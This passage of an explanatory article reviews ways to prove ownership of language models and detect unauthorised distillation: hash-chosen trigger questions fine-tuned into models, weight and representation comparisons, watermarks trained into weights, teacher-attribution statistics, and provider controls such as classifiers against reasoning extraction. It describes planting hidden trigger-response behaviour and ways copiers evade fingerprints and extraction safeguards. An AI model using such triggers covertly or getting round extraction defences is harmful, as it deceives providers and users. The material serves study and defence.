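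1. The owner writes a set of questions, usually ten, and a list of 256 short answers such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, the owner joins the question to the complete set of questions and the complete list of answers, and feeds the result into the hash function.
3. The last byte of the output is a number from 0 to 255, which picks the answer to that question from the list.
4. The owner fine-tunes the model to give these answers.

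To prove ownership, the owner reveals the questions, the list of answers and the hash function. Anyone can then recompute the expected answers and ask the suspect model the questions.

This makes a false claim of ownership harder. Someone who notices that a model answers "Sure" to a particular question cannot simply claim to have planted that answer, because the hash function will probably pick a different one. Rewording the question changes the expected answers to all the others as well. One attempt has a 1/256^k chance of getting all k answers right, or about 1 in 10²⁴ for ten questions.

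The actual test requires only two matches out of ten. A false claimant could record the model's natural answers, include them in the list of 256, and keep varying the set of questions until two answers matched. With a 1 in 256 chance of a match per question, this would take about 1,500 attempts on average, which a computer could do easily. The test therefore offers strong protection against false claims only if the owner shows many more than two matches or can prove that the questions existed before the model's release.

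Hashing also cannot stop someone from fine-tuning a second, genuine fingerprint into a copied model. Russinovich and colleagues settle the resulting ownership disputes by establishing whose fingerprint came first. Suppose a publisher releases a model, a second company fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, and a third company copies the result. The publisher and the second company can both show their fingerprints in the third company's model. But the publisher can also show its fingerprint in the second company's model, which establishes that the publisher's came first.

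### The chance of an accidental match

If an unrelated model gives each expected answer with probability p, and the answers are independent, it gives all k of them with probability p^k. The probability that it gives at least two is

1 − (1 − p)^k − kp(1 − p)^(k−1).

With ten questions and p = 1/256, the formula gives the earlier figure of about 1 in 1,500. A real model can give any answer, not just one of the 256 listed, so its chance of giving the expected one is usually lower. Russinovich and colleagues measured this chance in four models before planting any fingerprints, and it was always below 1 in 1,000. With p = 0.001, the false-positive rate is 4.48 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 22,000. A marked model that gives each expected answer 90% of the time passes the test in more than 99.99% of cases.

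They also set five requirements for a fingerprint and tested their method against them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Result for Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The fingerprint neither harms the model nor stands out | Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2%; the largest drop was 6% |
| Efficiency | The test takes few questions | One pass through the ten questions was enough for every unaltered model |
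| Persistence | The fingerprint survives changes in how the copier uses the model | Under seven different system prompts, the expected answers kept an average probability of 83% for natural questions and over 99% for random strings |
| Robustness | The fingerprint survives changes to the weights | Quantisation had little effect; fine-tuned models needed between 1 and 270 passes |
| Unforgeability | Nobody else can fabricate a claim | This depends on the hash function and the number of matches, as described above |

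The persistence result comes from training the model on the fingerprint questions under many different system prompts. Without that training, an instruction to talk like a pirate removed the fingerprint from every chat model tested. The older hedgehog design was even more fragile in the same tests. A system prompt that only asked for courteous answers lowered the probability of the fingerprint answer to below 4%.

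The robustness result needs more caution, because each repetition of the questions gives an unrelated model another chance to produce the expected answers. If p is 0.001 and the answers vary independently, an unrelated model would pass the test about 2.5% of the time when each question is asked 25 times, and about 72% of the time when each is asked 270 times. Some of the models had a much lower p, so repeated questioning can still be informative. But the tester has to account for the repetitions when calculating the false-positive rate, and 1 in 22,000 no longer applies.

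### Resemblances that nobody planted

An owner who released a model without a planted fingerprint cannot add one to copies that others already hold. The owner can instead look for features that the model has anyway.

Comparing weights position by position fails if the copier has rearranged them. Suppose one neuron in a network has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 5, and another has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 7. If the copier swaps the two neurons, the network still computes the same thing, but each of these positions now holds a different number. Multiplying each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31 in either order.

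HuRef, a method published in 2023, uses the same idea on a larger scale. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), it combines weight matrices from the model's attention and feed-forward layers into terms that stay the same when someone rearranges the weights. It turns these terms into an image so people can compare two models by eye. The owner can prove cryptographically that the image is genuine.

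REEF compares the lists of internal values, called representations, that two models produce as they process the same inputs. It uses a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) to check whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. The order of the values does not affect the score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *REEF* that the similarity between a model and its rearranged or rescaled copy stayed at 1.

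They also reported that HuRef's score fell almost to zero when they rearranged the weights, which is surprising given its design. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a newer test with four kinds of rearrangement. In that test, HuRef's score and REEF remained stable, while direct weight comparison got much worse. The two tests may have rearranged the weights differently.

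REEF has a different weakness. In the experiments reported in *FNF* (2026), CKA, the similarity measure REEF uses, gave high scores even to pairs of clearly unrelated models, so a high score is weak evidence of copying. CKA also failed to identify the origin of Solar 10.7B, whose developers had expanded the 32 layers of Mistral 7B to 48.

### How well the methods work on public models

Shao and colleagues built a benchmark called LeaFBench to compare fingerprints that don't have to be inserted into a model beforehand. It contains 149 versions of seven base models, with between 1.1 and 14 billion parameters. Some versions have altered weights, through fine-tuning, quantisation or merging with another model. Others run with different system prompts or sampling settings, or with document search.

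The table gives each method's AUC and, in the last column, its detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen derivative of the original scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it compares | Access to the suspect | AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | White-box | 0.995 | 99% |
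| HuRef | Rearrangement-proof combinations of weights | White-box | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Internal representations | White-box | 0.896 | 63% |
| Gradient | How the weights would change in training | White-box | 0.798 | 37% |
| TRAP | Replies to specially optimised prompts | Black-box | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | Statistical distribution of answers | Black-box | 0.654 | 36% |
| LLMmap | Answers to hand-picked questions | Black-box | 0.632 | 39% |
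| SEF | Average meaning of answers | Black-box | 0.581 | 28% |

PDF and HuRef perfectly separated derivatives from unrelated models for six of the seven base models, all except TinyLlama. Shao and colleagues suggest that separately trained models end up with weights different enough to identify each model almost uniquely. Unrelated models may look more alike when they process the same inputs, which would explain the weaker results for REEF and the gradient method. PDF is also one of the methods behind a public dispute over the Pangu Pro MoE model.

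Every black-box method caught less than 40% of the derivatives. They did particularly badly when the original was a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. With Qwen2.5-14B, for example, TRAP's AUC was 0.889 when the original was the instruction-following version and 0.504 when it was the base version. Shao and colleagues think that instruction-following models give more consistent answers and so are easier to identify. These results show that an owner who planted nothing was in a weak position in 2025 if the suspect's weights were private. They do not rule out black-box testing in general, because the benchmark leaves out planted fingerprints such as Chain & Hash.

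### Finding distinctive prompts

An owner can try to do better by searching for prompts that get an unusual but repeatable answer from the model. *RoFL* (Tsai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with a string of random tokens and extends it with tokens to which the model assigns a very low probability. It records the model's most probable response, then changes the prompt token by token to make that response as reliable as possible. The search can run on several fine-tuned versions of the model at once and with different system prompts, so that the prompt also works on altered copies.

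The method depends on prompts so strange that nothing like them appears in normal training data. Unrelated models are therefore unlikely to respond in the same way, and fine-tuning is unlikely to change the response. Tsai and colleagues tested four models, their own fine-tuned versions of each, and nine public descendants of Llama 2. They summarise RoFL's robustness as about 100%, against about 50% for Instructional Fingerprinting.

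Anyone with a copy of the model can run the same search, so the owner has to prove that they found the prompts first. Before releasing the model, the owner publishes a hash of each prompt and its response in a public ledger. This shows when the owner had the prompts without revealing them. If the owner later suspects that another model is a copy, they first test it with newly generated prompts, which keeps the registered ones secret from the suspected copier. The owner reveals a registered prompt only when making the accusation. Publishing hashes before release would also close the gap in Chain & Hash, because a false claimant could no longer adjust the questions after seeing the model.

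Tsai and colleagues assume that the copier does not filter prompts or answers. This is a significant assumption because their prompts look like gibberish. They list filtering among the attacks that RoFL does not withstand.

### Using the owner's model as a judge

A newer black-box method needs no strange prompts. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, build on the observation that a model words its answer to the same question differently each time, while the probabilities behind the answers stay fairly stable. The owner cannot see the suspect model's probabilities, but can feed its answers into the original model and see what probability the original assigns to each token.

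This alone is not enough, because any competent model assigns high probability to predictable text. Yang and colleagues therefore feed the same answers into three public reference models, which gives a grid of probabilities with a row for each model and a column for each token. They train a small neural network to turn each grid into a vector, so that answers from the same model have vectors that are close together. The suspect's final score combines how close it is to the original with how much closer it is to the original than to the reference models.

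At a false-positive rate of 3%, the method detected between 89% and 93% of the derivatives of three reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. A simpler test without the reference models detected 63% to 72%, and HuRef, which needs the suspect's weights, detected 91% to 92%. Detection rates varied more among ordinary chat models, with 100% for Qwen2.5, 87% for Mistral and 54% for Llama 3.1. Asking more questions improves detection. For the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 69% with three questions to 89% with 20.

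This is a large improvement on the black-box methods in LeaFBench, though the two sets of results come from different models and cannot be compared exactly. The method still makes too many errors to settle a case. With a threshold fixed in advance, it classified between 82% and 96% of models correctly, depending on the original model. Fine-tuning and merging weakened the signal, as expected, because they change the model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues recommend using the result as supporting evidence, not definitive proof.

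### A watermark trained into the weights

A planted answer fails completely if the copy gives a slightly different reply. A watermark consists of many small biases, so it can lose some of them and remain detectable. Gloaguen and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a model to watermark its own answers, but only in a domain that the owner keeps secret, which in their main example is French.

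One fingerprinting method starts with a frozen copy of the model. It then trains the model to reproduce the frozen copy's probabilities, with a green-list watermark added on French text and without it on other text. The trained model therefore favours green tokens when it answers in French, without any watermarking software.

To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the answers together and counts green tokens in the usual way. Gloaguen and colleagues estimate that this costs about 20 cents at GPT-5 prices. With the false-positive rate set at 1 in 1,000, they detected the mark in every run on all three of their models, across 25 common changes and five attempts aimed specifically at the mark. None of quantisation, deleting half the weights or fine-tuning on French conversations removed it. An AI judge did not flag any of the questions.

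Their design can make the model's free writing worse, a problem they mostly missed in their own evaluation. They used a bonus of δ = 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e⁴, or about 55. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, rebuilt the 8-billion-parameter version and confirmed that its accuracy on a French benchmark fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. But the benchmark uses tasks such as multiple-choice questions, where the model can still choose the correct answer despite the bias. In free writing, many continuations are possible, and the bonus often favours a poor one.

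Hwang and colleagues therefore gave the model 500 creative-writing prompts in French. The fingerprint raised the perplexity of the model's texts from 4.63 to 28.27. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and it is lower for natural text. GPT-5's quality rating of the texts fell from 7.76 to 3.73 on a scale of 1 to 10. Hwang and colleagues also found that the figure Gloaguen and colleagues had reported as perplexity was the average entropy of the model's predictions, which shows much less of the damage.

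French-speaking customers would presumably notice a loss of that size. With the bonus reduced to δ = 2, the mark survived all the changes tested, but perplexity was still more than twice that of the original model. At δ = 1, detection was no longer reliable.

### Why a fingerprint can be sparser than a text watermark

Designers of text watermarks want to recognise a single passage, which may be short, whereas someone testing a suspect model can keep asking questions to collect more text. With γ = 0.25, a passage of 200 tokens needs about 12 percentage points more green tokens than chance predicts to reach a score of z = 4. If the tester pools 1,000 answers of that length, an excess of about 0.4 percentage points is enough, if all the tokens count as independent evidence. Removing repeated sequences reduces the number of usable tokens, but the advantage of pooling is still very large.

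Hwang and colleagues use this freedom to put the mark only where it does little harm. Their near-tie restriction gives a green token the bonus only if its logit is within a set distance τ of the highest logit. In the earlier example of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the second and third tokens are green and δ is 4. The ordinary green list raises the third token's probability from 9% to 26%, although it was the least suitable. With τ = 1.5, only the second token receives the bonus, and the third token's probability falls below 1%.

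To test a suspect model, the owner runs its answers through the original model, finds the positions where the original's two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, and counts green tokens only at those positions. The owner therefore has to keep both the original model and the key.

Hwang and colleagues proved that the choice of tokens affects how natural the text is, even when the mark is equally strong. Two groups of green tokens with equal total probability and equal bonuses provide the same expected evidence, but the text becomes less natural if the bonus goes to the group whose tokens are less likely on average. An experiment supported this. With one setting of τ, a mark restricted to near-ties raised perplexity by 4%, while an equally strong mark spread over randomly chosen green tokens raised it by 25%. The unrestricted mark had raised it about sixfold.

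With the stricter settings, 256 tokens were too few to detect the sparser mark, but as expected, its score rose steadily with more answers and eventually passed the threshold. Across four models, the restriction gave better text for the same reliability of detection. This removes most of the objection to the French fingerprint for an owner who can ask many questions.

### What reaches a distilled student

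Nearly all of these tests involve models that contain the original's weights in some form. The experiments with backdoored teachers and five earlier fingerprint designs showed that fingerprints that depend on secret questions rarely carry over to a student model. RoFL's prompts are just as unlikely to appear in a copier's training data, and Tsai and colleagues state that their method gives no protection against distillation.

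Comparisons of weights cannot identify the teacher either, but they can identify the model that the student started from. In the LeaFBench results, HuRef achieved a perfect AUC of 1.000 for models modified by distillation. Shao and colleagues collected these models as derivatives of each base model, so the score reflects how well HuRef identifies the base model, not the teacher. If a copier trained Llama's weights on answers from a different company's model, for example, HuRef would correctly identify Llama but provide no evidence about the other company's model.

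The probability method is harder to classify. A student that learned to write like its teacher might produce answers to which the teacher assigns unusually high probability, so the method might detect distillation, but it could also lead an owner to accuse a distiller of stealing weights. Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuned, merged and quantised copies, and copies with changed prompts, but not students with separate weights.

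A watermark trained into the weights has the best chance of being inherited, because it appears in every ordinary French answer. Gloaguen and colleagues used a window of one preceding token and a strong bonus, the conditions under which students most easily inherit an output watermark. A copier who collected only English answers would still not pick up the watermark. The near-tie version would probably be harder to inherit, since fewer tokens carry it. In the only direct evidence so far, a comparison by Sun and colleagues, an ordinary detector found no trace of a similar watermark in any student. Nobody has yet reported trying the more sensitive tests for inherited watermarks on such a student.

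## The case for detecting distillation without a planted mark

An owner cannot add a watermark to answers that customers have already received. Anthropic reported the campaigns against Claude in February 2026, months before it began marking Claude's text, so a student trained on those answers could not have inherited a watermark from them. Some researchers argue that the copying is still detectable, because a student picks up its teacher's habits. A few habits are easy to see. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* found headings such as "## Step 1" in all 200 maths answers it examined from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the phrase "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most are subtler, and testers look for them statistically over many answers.

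### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The obvious test is to measure how well the suspect predicts each candidate teacher's answers, usually by its loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the suspect gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. But some teachers produce text that every model predicts well, so a low loss alone does not show that the suspect was trained on a teacher's answers.

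Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.5 on teacher A's answers and 0.9 on teacher B's, which makes A look like the teacher. If an earlier version of the suspect had losses of 0.55 and 1.2, its loss has fallen by only 0.05 on A's answers but by 0.3 on B's. The larger drop suggests that the developer trained the suspect on B's answers between the two versions.

The earlier version is the reference. It can be the base model that the developer started from, a previous release, or a smaller model from the same family. The tester collects each candidate's answers to a set of public questions and computes

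score = reference's loss − suspect's loss.

The candidate with the highest average score is the most likely teacher. The tester needs token probabilities from the suspect and the reference, but only text from the candidates.

The researchers tested this on 19 students they had trained, each with four candidate teachers. The method identified the right teacher for all 19, while using the suspect's loss alone identified it for only two. For seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the method also picked R1 out of ten candidates. It failed for all seven when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. This is a problem for outsiders investigating closed models, because many of them show customers only a summary of their reasoning.

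Choosing the most likely teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the suspect had a teacher at all. The test for the second task used the margin between the two highest-scoring candidates. It reported distillation only if the margin was significantly above a threshold on two sets of questions and both sets pointed to the same teacher. It detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't.

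The right threshold also varies from case to case. On one question set, the test missed s1.1-32B, a public student of R1, because its margin of 0.105 was below the threshold of 0.176 that the researchers derived from six other students of R1. The threshold that worked best for the researchers' own students, 0.067, would have detected it.

The researchers also removed the true teacher from the list, so the correct result was no match. The test made no mistakes when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher. When they had used only students of other teachers, it matched five of the 19 students to a wrong teacher.

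### Working from text alone

An investigator may have no suitable reference model, or may unknowingly pick the wrong one. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two students of R1. On maths questions, the reference-based method identified R1 for all 12 models when the references were the students' original base models. It identified R1 for only three when the references were the R1 students themselves, because those references already carried R1's influence. Even with the right references, it identified R1 for none of the 12 on one set of conversational questions and for four on another.

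SCOUT, a detection method, needs only text. It replaces every word with its part of speech, so "Let me compute" and "Let me check" become the same pattern, and counts patterns of three to five words. It averages the counts over many answers to build a profile of each candidate source model. It then discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates and measures how far the suspect model's answers are from each profile.

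Some profiles are close to almost everyone's writing, so SCOUT also measures how far the other candidates are from the same profile:

Z = (suspect's distance − other candidates' average distance) / standard deviation of the other candidates' distances.

If the suspect's distance from Claude is 0.3, and its distances from the other candidates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, Z is −2. The candidate with the lowest Z is the most likely teacher.

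SCOUT identified R1 for all 12 models on all four sets of questions, but these models descend from just two students of a single teacher, which makes the result less impressive. In a broader test with three different teachers, SCOUT detected 18 of 19 students newly trained on maths and 15 of 19 newly trained on conversations. It never identified a wrong teacher when the true one was missing from the list. In the same test, the reference-based method identified a wrong teacher for 10 of the 19 maths students when the threshold came from other teachers, twice as many as in the original paper.

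SCOUT is much less reliable at identifying the exact teacher when the list of candidates includes closely related models. But it is still the better choice for an investigator who has only API access and does not know how the suspect model was made.

### Which habits survive rewriting

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a text reveal the model that wrote it. They trained classifiers on layout (such as length, headings and punctuation), grammar and vocabulary statistics, the words themselves, and a numerical summary of the meaning. They then altered the texts by removing the opening and closing words, formatting, capital letters and punctuation, by having another model rewrite the texts, or by doing both.

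A classifier using all the features chose among eight models from different families and correctly identified the source of 81% of the original texts. After both changes it was right for 56%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy fell from 52% to 23% for the classifier that used only layout and from 80% to 54% for the one that used only words, so word choice held up better than layout.

They also tested whether a classifier could tell a student's text from its teacher's. Guessing would be right half the time.

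| Teacher and student | Original text | Stripped | Rewritten | Rewritten and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 74.3% | 71.3% | 67.4% | 65.6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | 99.7% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 2 2B | 76.9% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 62.8% |

These figures measure the differences between student and teacher, so a high figure means that the student has a recognisable style of its own, not that it inherited its teacher's habits. An owner who only checks whether the suspect's text looks like the teacher's could therefore miss a real student. The owner needs to find habits that the student shares with its teacher but not with unrelated models. Jang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of such habits, since the student models in their study reproduced the grammatical patterns most characteristic of their own teachers.

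### Why a similarity score is not a p-value

Unrelated models can also have similar patterns in their outputs, because developers train on many of the same web pages and public datasets, and the web now contains a lot of text written by chatbots. A high similarity score is evidence of copying only if independently developed models rarely score as high.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, fine-tuned separate versions of an open model on text from GPT, Claude and Gemini. They attributed each text from a suspect model to the family whose version predicted it best, after adjusting for how well each version predicted text from unrelated models. For six public student models with known teachers, they attributed between 63% and 94% of the texts to the right family. The figures were equally high for models with no reported teacher. Claude was the closest match for 85% of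 the texts from Kimi K2.6, for example, and GPT for 91% of those from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Ko and colleagues found that 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts resembled Claude more than GPT or Gemini. They describe this only as resemblance, and it does not mean that Kimi is 85% likely to be a copy of Claude. In another of their experiments, a five-family version of the classifier, trained on older models, attributed 32.5% of texts from newer Gemini models to Claude. Unless Google trained Gemini on Claude's answers, a model can look like Claude to this classifier simply because it is newer, which may also explain Kimi's result.

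Turning 85% into a p-value requires scores from models known to be innocent. Suppose a tester finds 50 such models and they all score below 60%. The formula used earlier for decoy keys then gives p = 1/51, or about 0.02. Now suppose the tester instead chooses 50 newer innocent models, and 20 of them score 85% or higher. The p-value becomes 21/51, or about 0.41. The suspect's score is the same in both cases, but it looks suspicious only when compared with the first set of models.

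The owner of a watermark key avoids this problem by generating decoy keys the same way as the real one. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues more generally that an outsider can't estimate the false-positive rate of a test for whether a model trained on particular data, because that requires knowing how the developer chose the training data. The main exceptions are tests on data containing something the owner chose at random, such as a string or a watermark. A teacher model's ordinary habits weren't chosen at random, and other models may have them for reasons other than distillation.

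Very small p-values do not remove the difficulty, because they may show only that the ranking was not random, rather than that the model was copied. For the 19 students trained for the reference-based experiments, the p-values were as low as 4 × 10⁻¹²¹. This is 0.25²⁰⁰, the probability that the true teacher would come first among four candidates on 200 questions in a row if the ranking were random. But an innocent model that had drifted slightly towards one candidate's style could produce the same result.

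The researchers ran into this problem in a test for students of OpenAI's o1, which uses unusually many special characters. They measured whether a suspect model had come to favour those characters in o1's answers. Gemma 3 12B, their innocent control, gave a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which showed that its preference was real but not where it came from. All four of their o1 students had a stronger preference than Gemma, so the researchers gave more weight to the size of the preference than to the p-value.

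Relationships between the candidate models also make matches harder to interpret. When the researchers tested OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, the best matches were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. These matches could arise without OpenAI having copied its Chinese competitors, because the same method had suggested that R1 might have learned from o1, and OpenAI may well have used o1 to train GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS also has no suitable earlier version to serve as a reference, so the researchers relied mainly on the much older GPT-2 XL. They treat these results as preliminary.

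### Building a comparison group

If suitable innocent models do not exist, a tester can train some. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, call these shadow models and use them as follows:

1. The owner of the teacher uses its logs to find questions that the suspect's developer sent to the teacher. The experiment used 500.
2. The tester trains 50 distilled shadows on the teacher's reasoning and 50 independent shadows on reference answers from a public dataset. Each shadow sees a random half of the questions.
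3. For each question, the tester measures how well every shadow predicts the teacher's reasoning, and fits one bell curve to the distilled shadows' scores and another to the independent shadows' scores.
4. The suspect's evidence on that question is the logarithm of a ratio, the height of the distilled curve at the suspect's score divided by the height of the independent curve. The tester adds up this evidence over all the questions.
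5. The tester computes the same total for every independent shadow and ranks the suspect among them.

A single question provides little evidence. Suppose the distilled shadows give the teacher's tokens an average log-probability of −0.6 and the independent shadows −0.9, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the suspect scores −0.7. The log-likelihood ratio is (0.2² − 0.1²) / (2 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.17, so the score is only about 1.2 times as likely for a distilled model as for an independent one. Over 500 such questions, the total is about 83. If the questions were independent, that would mean a likelihood ratio of about e^83 to 1, but they are not. The final ranking avoids this problem because the dependence affects the shadows' totals in the same way.

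With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and suspects based on Llama 3.2 3B, the test detected every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02 and flagged none of the independent ones. With 50 independent shadow models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 shadow models, just as it would take 999 decoy keys, but each shadow model must be trained separately, which would be extremely expensive for a suspect the size of a leading commercial model.

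The p-value is also valid only if an innocent suspect is interchangeable with the independent shadows. Chen and Du ensured this by giving the suspects and shadows the same base model and training procedure. Real developers use many sources of data and several stages of training, most of them secret.

A developer who never used Qwen could train the same Llama model on reasoning published by DeepSeek. That model would probably predict Qwen's reasoning better than shadows that had seen only reference answers. If it did better than all 50 shadows, it would get the same p-value of 0.02 as a real copy. The experiment did not include a model trained on reasoning from a source other than Qwen, although such models are common.

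The tester could add a group of shadow models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, and other groups for other plausible training histories. To be cautious, the tester would then report the largest p-value from any group. Even that p-value could be too low if the tester didn't include the suspect's real history.

A negative result does not rule out distillation either. Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning could prevent every method they tried from identifying an earlier teacher.

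## The case for limiting copying while it happens

A tester can examine a student model only after the copier has the capability it wanted, and if the copier has published the model's weights, nobody can recall them. Some providers therefore argue for focusing on the point of access, while the copier is still sending prompts. They may have to act quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

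Safety is one reason to limit copying while it happens. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antidistillation Sampling* that students often fail to inherit a teacher's safe behaviour, such as its resistance to prompts designed to get round its restrictions. Anthropic gives this as one of its main reasons for opposing unauthorised distillation. Proving that someone copied a model does not add safeguards to a copy already in circulation.

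### What a copier gains

Limiting copying early is worth more when the student model gains more ability from it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that, for the models of its time, training open models on a commercial model's answers improved their style and made them better at following instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a strong base model, but that a group with an equally good base model could easily mimic a competitor's behaviour.

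Developers have since built reasoning models, and a student trained on their reasoning learns from how the teacher reached an answer as well as from the answer. Anthropic tested such students on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software problems. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's October 2026 announcement, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

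The student that saw only summaries failed 28.2% of the tasks, about 44% more than the 19.6% failed by the student that saw full reasoning. That is a good reason to hide the full reasoning. But both students learned from Claude, so the gap of 8.6 percentage points measures only what full reasoning adds to summaries. A copier who never sees the full reasoning can still get a model that solves about 72% of the tasks, although some of that ability may come from the student's earlier training.

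OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tasks. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning. The 2023 result is therefore a poor guide to what a copier can gain now, at least when it can obtain the teacher's reasoning.

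Distillation also helps some copiers more than others. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the largest jumps come in areas where a laboratory has not yet built its own training process. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier obtains and on the computing power available for training. A provider that cannot stop collection altogether can therefore still weaken the student by slowing collection.

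### Controlling who gets what

Providers can start by checking who opens an account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and in February 2026 it reported tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

The next step is to look for patterns in the traffic. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full is unremarkable on its own, but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic trains classifiers to recognise such patterns and shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

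Other controls restrict the reasoning itself. Claude's API returns reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer rule that each block must come back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything differs, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it drop the block, in which case Claude answers without seeing its earlier reasoning.

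Anthropic introduced the rule for accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because abuse was most concentrated in new accounts. It has since applied the rule to all API accounts on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On those two models and some others, only the account that created a reasoning block, or an account linked to it, can use the block again. This makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue its collected conversations from a new account.

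Anthropic also screens requests for attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that the company's two-stage classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since September 24, 2026, customers have also had to pay for requests blocked by certain safeguards with false-positive rates below 0.1%, so repeated extraction attempts cost money even when they yield nothing.

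Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began. A response based on testing the finished student model could not come that quickly, because the student must first be trained.

### How much the controls achieved

Anthropic estimates that its new safeguards cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by 90 to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). If a copier needed a fixed amount of reasoning and could not increase its efforts, a month's collection would take ten months after a 90% cut and more than eight years after a 99% cut, and the model being copied would probably be out of date by then.

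That is a large effect, but a distiller can also train on final answers and summaries, which the SWE-bench result suggests are still valuable. The estimate includes only the distillers that Anthropic recognised, so better concealment could look like a reduction in harvesting.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) also notes that nobody outside the company has measured the reduction. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the full set of defences, and does not know how long the gains will last. The October figures are best read as results against the distillers Anthropic had seen by then, who had had little time to adapt.

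In OpenAI's internal benchmark, the success rate for extracting protected reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. Six AI models carried out the attacks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. If real attempts succeeded at those rates, 100,000 of them would yield 54,000 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 200 from the newer one. However, the benchmark tests only the attacks OpenAI thought to include, and a determined copier may find others.

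OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents this as one layer of a system that also includes campaign detection and enforcement. The company has banned between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week, often closing whole networks at once. According to 新智元, its stated aim is to leave distillers with less material, obtained more slowly and at a higher cost. This aim is more modest and more realistic than preventing distillation.

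### What honest customers pay

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier would wrongly block 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. If customers also sent 1,000 extraction attempts and the classifier caught them all, half of the requests it blocked would be legitimate. Anthropic concedes that some customers whose legitimate requests are blocked may also have to pay for an answer they never received.

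The rule about unchanged conversations makes more work for developers. Many programs edit a conversation as it runs, for instance by shortening old messages to save space, inserting reminders or changing the available tools. Anthropic offers replacements for the common cases and supports legitimate editing, but developers have to adapt their software. If they let the API drop the affected reasoning instead, Claude may use many more tokens to finish the task. However, consistent conversations also let the API reuse earlier processing more often, which reduces cost and delay.

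Hiding a model's reasoning also makes the model harder for its users to supervise. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an autonomous system is doing. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often shows the first sign that the system has gone wrong, and without it a faulty process may run longer before anyone notices. The provider could still monitor the reasoning, but that does not help a company that wants to check its own system. Protecting a model from imitation therefore conflicts with letting customers oversee it.

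Limiting copying also costs the provider money. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and described the lost revenue as meaningful. Distillers are paying customers and defences are expensive, so a provider concerned only with income over the next few months would have little reason to act.

### Making the answers less useful for training

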